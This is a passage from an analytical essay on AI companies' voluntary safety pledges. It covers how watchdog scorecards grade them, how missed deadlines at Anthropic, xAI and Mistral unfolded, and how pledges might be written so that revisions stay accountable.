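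The index's graders found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. After the index's previous edition, an OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the company rigorously tested its models with internal and independent experts. That can be true even if the tests come too late to protect anyone during internal use.

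The index has several weaknesses, some of which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it often can't tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. Companies so rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, for instance, that the institute doesn't try to assess it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

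Small changes in a grade also mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, and one line of the institute's report still lists it as a C+. The institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, so a company's grade could fall even if its behaviour hadn't changed. Graders choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the graders disagreed.

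Some indicators have little to do with whether a company keeps its own promises. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. OpenAI might also question the neutrality of one grader, the president of Encode, which sponsored SB 53 and disputed how OpenAI interpreted its own framework. The institute says it chose graders without conflicts of interest.

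SaferAI's method is easier to check, because readers can compare each score with the quotation behind it. But the researchers scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not the commitment's quality. A company could score well for promising an audit, then hire an auditor with little expertise. The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on its framework, but much lower in the index, which also counts research and testing.

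Neither scorecard is designed to show whether a company kept a particular pledge. The institute's grading sheets are more useful for that than its grades, because they collect the evidence on each company in one place.

A regulator such as the EU's AI Office could check many of the claims that watchdogs have to take on trust. But it may keep its findings confidential. A company can partly make up for this by pledging to publish any regulator's finding that it missed a target.

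### What can follow a miss

Companies and lawmakers have five main ways to respond to a missed target, and companies have mostly used the cheapest.

| Response | Where it has been used | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an explanation | Anthropic, for its late tests in 2024 and its partly unmet alignment goal in 2026 | Outsiders could dispute the reasons; Anthropic relaxed the testing rule and retired the goal |
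| Set a new date and leave the old one visible | Anthropic, for a security project due in May 2026 | Anthropic reported the work "broadly achieved" after the new date |
| Require the board's approval | Anthropic, for every change to its policy | Four revisions since February 2026; outsiders can't tell whether the board has ever refused one |
| Delay a release | Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November 2026, though not over a missed date | Too early to judge |
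| Pay a penalty | Available under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act | No fine appears to have followed the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex |

Explaining a missed target takes little effort but can attract bad publicity, which may be why so many companies stopped reporting on their climate targets for 2020. A pledge should therefore require an explanation. Moving a date once is reasonable, but a company that can do it repeatedly has no real deadline. Requiring the board's approval could limit this, provided the company publishes the board's reasons.

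Delaying a release hurts a company most, because the company gives up revenue and may fall behind competitors. But a severe consequence gives the company a reason to hide the problem. Williams and Freund describe this incentive in Anthropic's old policy. Reaching a capability threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt costly protections or pause, so it had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. A company that must hold back a model until it finishes some safety work has a similar incentive to declare the work finished. An outside check therefore matters more when the consequence is a delay than when it is only an apology.

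Anthropic still commits to delaying its most capable models in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The other is when all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. It admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. The index's graders want Anthropic to restore its earlier pause commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) warns that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a lasting replacement.

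Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace. This is a better argument against an open-ended pause than against holding one model back until a specific task is done. A pledge could start with a mild response and become stricter:

> If we miss a date, we will say so within seven days, explain why and set a new date no more than 90 days after the original. Any further delay will need our board's approval, and we will publish the board's reasons. If we miss the new date for a safeguard, we will not release a more capable model until an outside reviewer confirms that the safeguard works.

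The last sentence covers only safeguards because holding back a model over a late policy paper would be disproportionate. The company might still object that a competitor could release a similar model in the meantime. It could reduce this risk by choosing dates it is confident of meeting, though it would then have less reason to set ambitious ones.

### Working through a missed deadline

Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing its quarterly tests in 2024 is a useful example because the company reported it itself. An outsider would need six pieces of information to judge the delay:

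| What a company should publish | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| The original promise | The old policy, which is still online |
| The due date and the completion date | Only that the tests were three days late |
| The reason | Staff were improving their methods for drawing out a model's abilities |
| The effect on safety | "Minimal risk", in its own judgement |
| The next deadline | A new interval of six months |
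| Who approved the delay | Not stated |

The outsider should first ask whether the company missed the deadline. Anthropic said its policy had defined the interval ambiguously. If three months could run from either the start or the end of the previous tests, for example, the company should give the due date under each reading.

The next step is to find out what the company did during the delay. Three days hardly matter if nothing else happened, but they matter a great deal if the company released a more capable model before it had the results. Anthropic's account doesn't cover this. An outsider could check by comparing the company's test dates with its release dates, if it published both.

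The reason for the delay also needs evidence. Anthropic could have shown how the models scored before and after the extra work. If the scores rose, the earlier tests had underestimated the models, and the delay was worthwhile.

Comparing this case with two missed deadlines for safety frameworks helps to separate a justified delay from an abandoned promise.

| Question | Anthropic's tests, 2024 | xAI's final framework, due May 2025 | Mistral's framework, due February 2025 |
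|---|---|---|---|
| Who drew attention to the miss? | The company | The Midas Project | Outside trackers |
| Did the company finish the work? | Yes, three days late | Yes, about three months late | Not by June 2026 |
| Was the result as good as promised? | Partly; some tests lacked basic techniques | Partly; xAI dropped the draft's example thresholds for hacking | There was no result |

Anthropic's delay looks harmless and probably justified. xAI eventually updated its framework as promised, but the new version was weaker in one important way. Mistral had in practice abandoned its promise, whatever its intentions.

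Difficult work can overrun by months, so a long delay doesn't prove that a company has given up. A delay is more worrying if the company hasn't set a new date. A public register could mark a promise as abandoned once it is 90 days overdue with no new date, and remove the mark when the company sets one or finishes the work. Mistral would have received the mark in May 2025. xAI would have received it on 8 August, 12 days before it published its final framework, unless it had set a new date.

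## Allowing revision without emptying the pledge

Sometimes a company misses a target because the target was wrong. Forcing the company to keep pursuing that target wastes effort and may reduce safety. But if the company can rewrite a promise whenever keeping it becomes difficult, others have little reason to rely on it. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when it dropped its best-known safety promise, and people who worry about the same risks still disagree about whether the company was right.

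### The case against fixed commitments

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of safety frameworks. He has since concluded that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. His worries about wasted effort and about following only the letter of a commitment come from his experience with Anthropic's old policy, which set out "AI Safety Levels", tiers of protection that got stricter as a model's capabilities grew.

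The old policy worked best on jailbreaks. To reach the third level, Anthropic had to make it much harder to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Staff had to build filters into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and make sure that partners selling the models followed the same rules. Many of the people involved had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something very similar to the policy, because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal. He is less sure the result was worth the effort.

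Karnofsky thinks the results in security were mixed. Anthropic built up its security work faster, but concentrated on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. He worries that more routine security suffered. Staff also disagreed about what the third level required. Some thought it required preventing skilled engineers with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

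But the timing of one change to the same standard gives outsiders good reason to be suspicious. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that the third level's security standard covers on 14 May 2025, the same month that it activated that level's protections. Anthropic reasoned, perhaps correctly, that few employees could steal the weights and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to put a dangerous model in many people's hands.

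The higher levels caused the most trouble. Staff generally understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve such security by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it just as much. The company could either gamble on approaches that were unlikely to succeed or improve its security gradually and hope that the requirements didn't apply soon. He also felt enormous pressure to find that models hadn't crossed the thresholds, though he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments.

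Even if this insider's account is entirely accurate, it is a better argument against unachievable commitments than against fixed ones, since the jailbreak goal was demanding and public, and it got difficult work done. Karnofsky partly agrees. He compares good safety goals to a runner's personal best, which motivates the runner more than the world record does, but he would avoid making most safety goals binding.

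### What Anthropic changed in Version 3.0

Anthropic's old promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), had an escape clause from the start. Williams and Freund explain that in 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

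| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready, unless the escape clause applies | Delay only in two situations that depend on what competitors are doing |
| Security against state-backed thieves | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such duty; a similar recommendation for the industry at a higher threshold |
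| New safety work | Whatever the next level required | Dated, non-binding goals in the roadmap |

Anthropic kept the protections it already had. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard was better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, but came to think that dropping the promise openly was better than either way of keeping it. Anthropic could have paused, which it believed would have prevented it from doing useful safety research. Or it could have used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk.

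Anthropic has since moved slightly back towards its old position. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In the current version of its policy, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where no commitment requires it. This describes the company's attitude, and an outsider could never show that Anthropic had not strongly considered a pause.

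### The critics' case

thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to support the company. When one critic complained that the policy didn't say when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Another critic, Oliver Habryka, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, accepts that he and others made the commitments sound more ironclad than they should have, and says this deserves criticism.

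The policy always stated that Anthropic could revise it, so a careful reader had some warning. But the employees who spoke about it confidently had read it too, and the company benefited from the impression they gave.

Neither thezvi nor Habryka thinks that Anthropic should have paused merely because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable". They argue that a company should face a penalty for breaking a promise even when breaking it is the right decision, because otherwise the next promise is less credible. For voluntary pledges, the penalty is mostly public anger. thezvi complains that Karnofsky treats this anger as a further reason to make fewer commitments, when it was the only thing enforcing them.

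This is a fair criticism, but the penalty works only if it depends on how the company behaved. If critics are as angry about an open, well-argued revision as about a secret one, companies will learn to revise in secret.

Chris Painter of METR, whom thezvi quotes, worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could rise so gradually that no single moment would set off an alarm. Other leading companies have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, as Williams and Freund feared, though not necessarily because Anthropic did.

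In April, thezvi promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that seven months later the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, that no incident forced the decision, and that the company might extend the delay in January. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the delay applies to pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of building a model.

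This was separate from the pause in general releases. In an essay quoted in Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic stopped those releases because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

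Six weeks is probably too short to settle thezvi's bet. Investors didn't seem to find the delay very costly, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The episode shows that a company can hold back a model without having promised to, but it is much weaker evidence that promises are unnecessary. Outsiders couldn't have predicted the decision from the policy, and no one could have accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it had gone ahead.

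### Rules and principles

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice between rules and principles. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies in advance what people must do. A principle, which some scholars call a standard, gives a general aim, such as driving with reasonable care, and someone judges afterwards whether a driver met it.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write than standards but less to follow and enforce, so they are most worthwhile for situations that come up often. This seems to favour standards for frontier AI, where only a few companies face each new problem and the problems keep changing. But Kaplow had in mind a court or regulator that applies the standard. Under a voluntary pledge, the company usually applies it to itself. thezvi raises this objection to the "strong argument" for safety expected of developers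 under Version 3.0.

John Braithwaite argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that precise rules can produce less certainty than principles in complex, fast-changing fields where large sums are at stake, partly because companies find ways around the rules. He suggested combining binding principles with non-binding rules. For an AI pledge, this would mean fixing what the company has to achieve and letting it change how it does so.

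### Six ways to limit revisions

Most safety frameworks already use if-then commitments, which require a safeguard once a model reaches a dangerous capability. A company then doesn't have to guess when the danger will arrive or pay for the safeguard years early. Amodei wants something similar in law. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he called for blocking models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

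Thomas says precise if-then commitments didn't work all that well because sensible thresholds were extremely hard to set years in advance. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic decided that the early signs of autonomy it had chosen as a trigger for stronger protections didn't justify them, and used those signs as a prompt for more testing instead. It has changed its threshold for automated research in three of the five versions of its policy published in 2026. These changes may all have been improvements, but a company can escape an if-then commitment by moving the threshold or by finding that its model falls just short. An outside judge would make both harder. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested giving this role to a federal centre, which could decide when a pause was warranted.

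A pledge can fix the duty but let the company change the method, so that the company isn't stuck with an obsolete tool. For example, Anthropic may change the details of its existing protections against biological weapons, but the measures must remain "equally or more robust". A company could abuse this freedom by choosing a weaker method and declaring it equivalent. The pledge should therefore name a test that any replacement has to pass and someone outside the company to run it.

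A stricter rule would allow only changes that strengthen a pledge. It would have stopped xAI from weakening its promise to notify law enforcement. But it would also have stopped Anthropic from dropping its requirement to use 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities, even after the company found that such specific methods could become outdated. Companies that can never loosen a promise will tend to write weak ones. They can also get around the rule by tightening one safeguard, dropping another and calling the result stronger overall. The rule is better suited to safeguards that already work than to ones nobody has built yet.

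Advance notice makes it harder for a company to loosen a promise just before a release. Anthropic's policy lets it publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. According to Thomas, staff had wide access to early discussion of the rewrite in January 2025, and even more of them could see drafts fairly similar to the published version for at least three months before publication. Anthropic could have given outsiders some of that time too. A company might avoid a notice period by calling a change a clarification, so the period should cover every change to the wording of a duty.

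A duty to publish reasons would expose the unexplained edits that Stelling and colleagues found in several frameworks. Anthropic generally gives reasons, but their quality varies. In April 2026 it said on its website that neither of two updates significantly changed the policy, but the policy's changelog described "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. Williams and Freund noticed that Version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. Anthropic links to marked-up comparisons for the later 2026 versions, but the earlier list has none for the complete rewrite in February. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, in which case a table of old and new duties would help more.

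Finally, a pledge can have an expiry date. The company agrees not to loosen it for two years, say, and then publicly renews, revises or drops it. This prevents both sudden changes and forgotten pledges, such as the White House commitments, which have no definite end. But a company might choose a term that ends just before the pledge becomes hard to keep. The pledge could discourage this by staying in force until the company has published its decision and its reasons.

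### A safeguard that fails two months before its deadline

These rules can produce very different results in the same situation. Suppose a developer has promised that by 1 September 2027 it will keep its model weights on chips that encrypt them, so that no employee acting alone can copy them. On 1 July its engineers discover a flaw in the chips that the manufacturer can't fix until 2028.

The engineers could instead limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes can leave each day, a thief would need 200 days to copy them, which should give the company time to notice.

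| Revision rule | What the developer can do on 1 July | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| If-then: encryption is due when a model reaches a threshold | Keep looking for a solution while no model has reached it; hold back any model that does | The developer has a strong reason to decide that its next model falls short |
| Fixed duty, changeable method | Switch to the data limit if it passes the agreed test | If nothing passes by 1 September, the developer misses the date |
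| Changes may only strengthen the pledge | Add the data limit, but keep the promise to encrypt | It will break the promise whatever it does |
| 60 days' notice | Announce a change that takes effect on 30 August | With 90 days' notice, the change would come four weeks after the deadline |
| Published reasons | Change the pledge at once and publish evidence of the flaw | The new promise may be much weaker |
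| Expiry on 31 December 2027 | Report the expected miss and propose new wording for the next term | The developer has no duty to use the data limit in the meantime |

The fixed duty works best here. Outsiders wanted protection against theft and didn't particularly care about the chips, so the developer can change its method without breaking its word. But the data limit isn't obviously as good as encryption. A patient employee might copy a small part of the weights each day, or find a connection that the limit doesn't cover. An outside tester should try to steal the weights before the developer claims to have kept its promise. If the tester succeeds, the developer should report that it missed its target.

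Someone should also check what the developer means by "infeasible". A flaw that nobody can fix before September is different from a chip that works but makes the model half as fast. In the second case the safeguard is possible, but the developer has decided it isn't worth the slowdown. That could be reasonable. Karnofsky argues for weighing the reduction in risk against the harm to the business, because burdensome safety rules that achieve little may provoke a backlash. But readers can judge the decision only if the developer admits to making this trade-off.

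Notice and published reasons are cheap enough to add to almost any pledge. Combined with a fixed duty, they might look like this:

> By 1 September 2027, no employee acting alone will be able to copy our model weights. We plan to use encrypted chips, but we may use any method that withstands an attempted theft by an outside tester. We will give 60 days' public notice before loosening this pledge. In the notice, we will show the old and new wording, give our evidence, and state whether the original safeguard is impossible or too costly. We will not release a more capable model during the notice period. If the protection is not in place on 1 September, we will record that date as missed, even if we have changed the pledge by then.

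The ban on releases is the most expensive part, and a company might accept only a shorter ban. It is meant to stop the company from weakening its promise just because a new model is ready to launch.

The developer might also object that the last sentence would leave a missed date on its record because of a flaw in someone else's chips. But it could publish the explanation next to the entry, and few readers would blame it for a manufacturer's mistake it had disclosed two months early. Without the last sentence, the developer could rewrite the pledge on 30 August and report two days later that it had met every target.
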